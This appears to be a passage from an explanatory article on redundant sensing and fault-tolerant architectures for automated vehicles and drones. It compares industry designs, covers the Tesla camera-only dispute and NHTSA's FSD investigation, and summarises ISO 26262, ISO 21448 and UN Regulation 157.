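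This design makes premise 4 false while keeping the accuracy of fusion. A fault can corrupt the comfort channel's estimate, but the other channels do not use that estimate and can overrule it. The channels still share some parts. In the simplified version that Werling and colleagues describe, the car needs an estimate of its own lane to decide whether an obstacle is in the way. That estimate comes from the camera and from a map with GPS, so a camera fault could affect both the camera channel and the lane estimate.

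### Backup computers, monitors and parallel filters

Robotaxis have no driver to take over, so they also need protection against computer failures. Waymo says its cars carry a second computer that runs continuously and can bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails, as well as backup steering, braking and power. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (Julitz, 2022) describes a related design in which two independent units process the sensor data and compare results. A second computer gives little protection against a silent sensor fault if it processes the same bad data in the same way.

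In a minimal-risk manoeuvre, the car stops safely, either in its lane or, if it can, by pulling over. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, designers typically put the software that monitors the system and controls this manoeuvre on a separate microcontroller, so the software keeps running if the main AI processor stalls.

Some research cars already had such monitors a decade ago. *Functional System Architectures towards Fully Automated Driving* (Taş, Kuhnt and colleagues, 2016) describes an Audi test car that compared its map and position with what its sensors detected, and switched to a safe state if they did not match. The developers of the race car Shelley ran its monitor on separate hardware and wrote it in a different programming language. Knight and Leveson's results suggest a limit to using a different language. It can prevent the same coding slip from occurring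 twice, but a programmer who misunderstands the geometry can make the same mistake in any language.

Channels can also lose their independence during development. *The Safety Shell* (2023) warns that developers may build the main perception system and the safety system too closely together. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a fallback perception path that does not use AI, which reduces the risk that it shares a training error with the main path. It also proposes a monitor that excludes inconsistent AI models before fusion.

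The open-source drone autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot run several complete Kalman filters in parallel. Each filter combines data from an inertial unit, the GPS receiver's position and data from other sensors in one shared state estimate. PX4 can run one filter for every pairing of an inertial unit with a magnetometer, so two of each allow four filters. ArduPilot can also assign different GPS receivers and barometers to different filters. Both autopilots fly on one filter's estimate and switch if another filter fits its measurements clearly better, whereas a federated filter averages its local estimates.

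Running a separate filter for each inertial unit works well when a unit jumps or gets stuck, because that unit's filter stops matching the other sensors. It works less well for slow drift, which keeps the innovations small. If all the filters use the same GPS receiver, a false position affects them all, and they may still agree.

The designs for which the shared parts are clearest compare as follows:

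| Design | Combined within a channel | Kept separate | Still shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye | Several cameras; radar and LiDAR | Camera model and radar-LiDAR model | Map, driving policy, final choice of path |
| BMW | All sensors in the comfort channel | Camera, LiDAR and radar safety checks | Lane estimate, speed reading, voter, arbiter, brakes |
| PX4 and ArduPilot | Inertial, GPS and other data in each filter | Filters with different inertial units | Processor, filter software, often GPS and power |

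Any system that compares channels also needs a common clock and a record of where each sensor is mounted, because a timing or alignment error can make two healthy channels seem to disagree. The arbiter is another shared part, and BMW's engineers keep theirs simple so that they can treat it as reliable.

The evidence for these designs varies. Anyone can inspect the autopilots' code. BMW's engineers have published their method, but they chose the numbers in their examples for clarity rather than realism. Mobileye and Waymo claim that their redundant designs improve safety, but even a good overall safety record would not show how much the redundancy contributed.

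### The dispute over adding sensors

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), now relies on cameras alone. In an August 2025 post on X, chief executive Elon Musk argued that LiDAR and radar reduce safety because, when they disagree with the cameras, it is unclear which sensor the system should follow.

This argument has some support. Comparing two sensors is not enough to identify which one is wrong, and in the simulated openpilot crashes, the fusion rules discarded correct radar readings. False alarms are also dangerous if they make a car stop unexpectedly on a motorway. If a camera and a radar each made one error in 100 hours, a car that stopped at every disagreement would stop about once every 50 hours.

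The opposing view is that a system needs disagreement between sensors to detect a fault. Removing the radar removes the disagreement, but the camera's errors remain and are harder to notice. A system can also respond well to a disagreement without resolving it, as LD3 does by stopping the car in its lane.

The dispute may be partly about radar quality. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Electrek, says that Musk conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available.

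The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating how Tesla's FSD handles poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

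Tesla developed an update to the software that detects poor visibility, and its own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, according to its opening notice.

In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for all material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency considers the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of camera-only sensing.

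These findings show that a camera-only system can fail to detect its own degradation. They also expose a weakness in relying on the driver as the backup, since a driver who gets no warning may not have time to react. They do not show that radar would have prevented the crashes, because NHTSA has not compared these cars with similar ones that use radar. A crash rate cannot be calculated from the nine crashes without the distance driven, which NHTSA has also requested.

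### What standards and UN rules require

Under ISO 26262, two elements are free from interference if no failure in one can cascade into the other. They are independent only if, in addition, no common cause can disable both. People who argue for loose coupling tend to conflate these properties. Channels that never exchange data may be free from interference but still fail from a common cause, so engineers who claim independence must analyse both cascading and common-cause failures.

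The standard lets engineers develop redundant parts to a less demanding safety level if the parts are independent and each can meet the safety requirement alone. Werling and colleagues explain that BMW's sensor channels do not qualify because none is reliable enough alone, so each must meet the original level. They also object that the standard calls for engineers to correct every known error, although a perception system will always miss some objects.

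ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera failing to detect a car against the sun. Developers must look for conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk and keep monitoring it after release. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) assign hardware, software and calibration faults to ISO 26262 and environmental interference to ISO 21448. A combination, such as a slightly misaligned LiDAR in fog, falls under both. Werling and colleagues therefore use a single safety concept. They criticise ISO 21448 as vague about how to turn a risk limit for the whole car into requirements for each component.

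UN Regulation No. 157 applies to systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. Under the regulation, a single perception malfunction should not create a hazard. The manufacturer must also have a strategy, such as slowing down or handing control back to the driver, for conditions that shorten the sensors' range. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The regulation does not prescribe particular types of sensor.

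The working party responsible for a broader UN regulation on automated driving adopted a draft on 23 January 2026. The *Survey* gives June as the expected month for the final vote.
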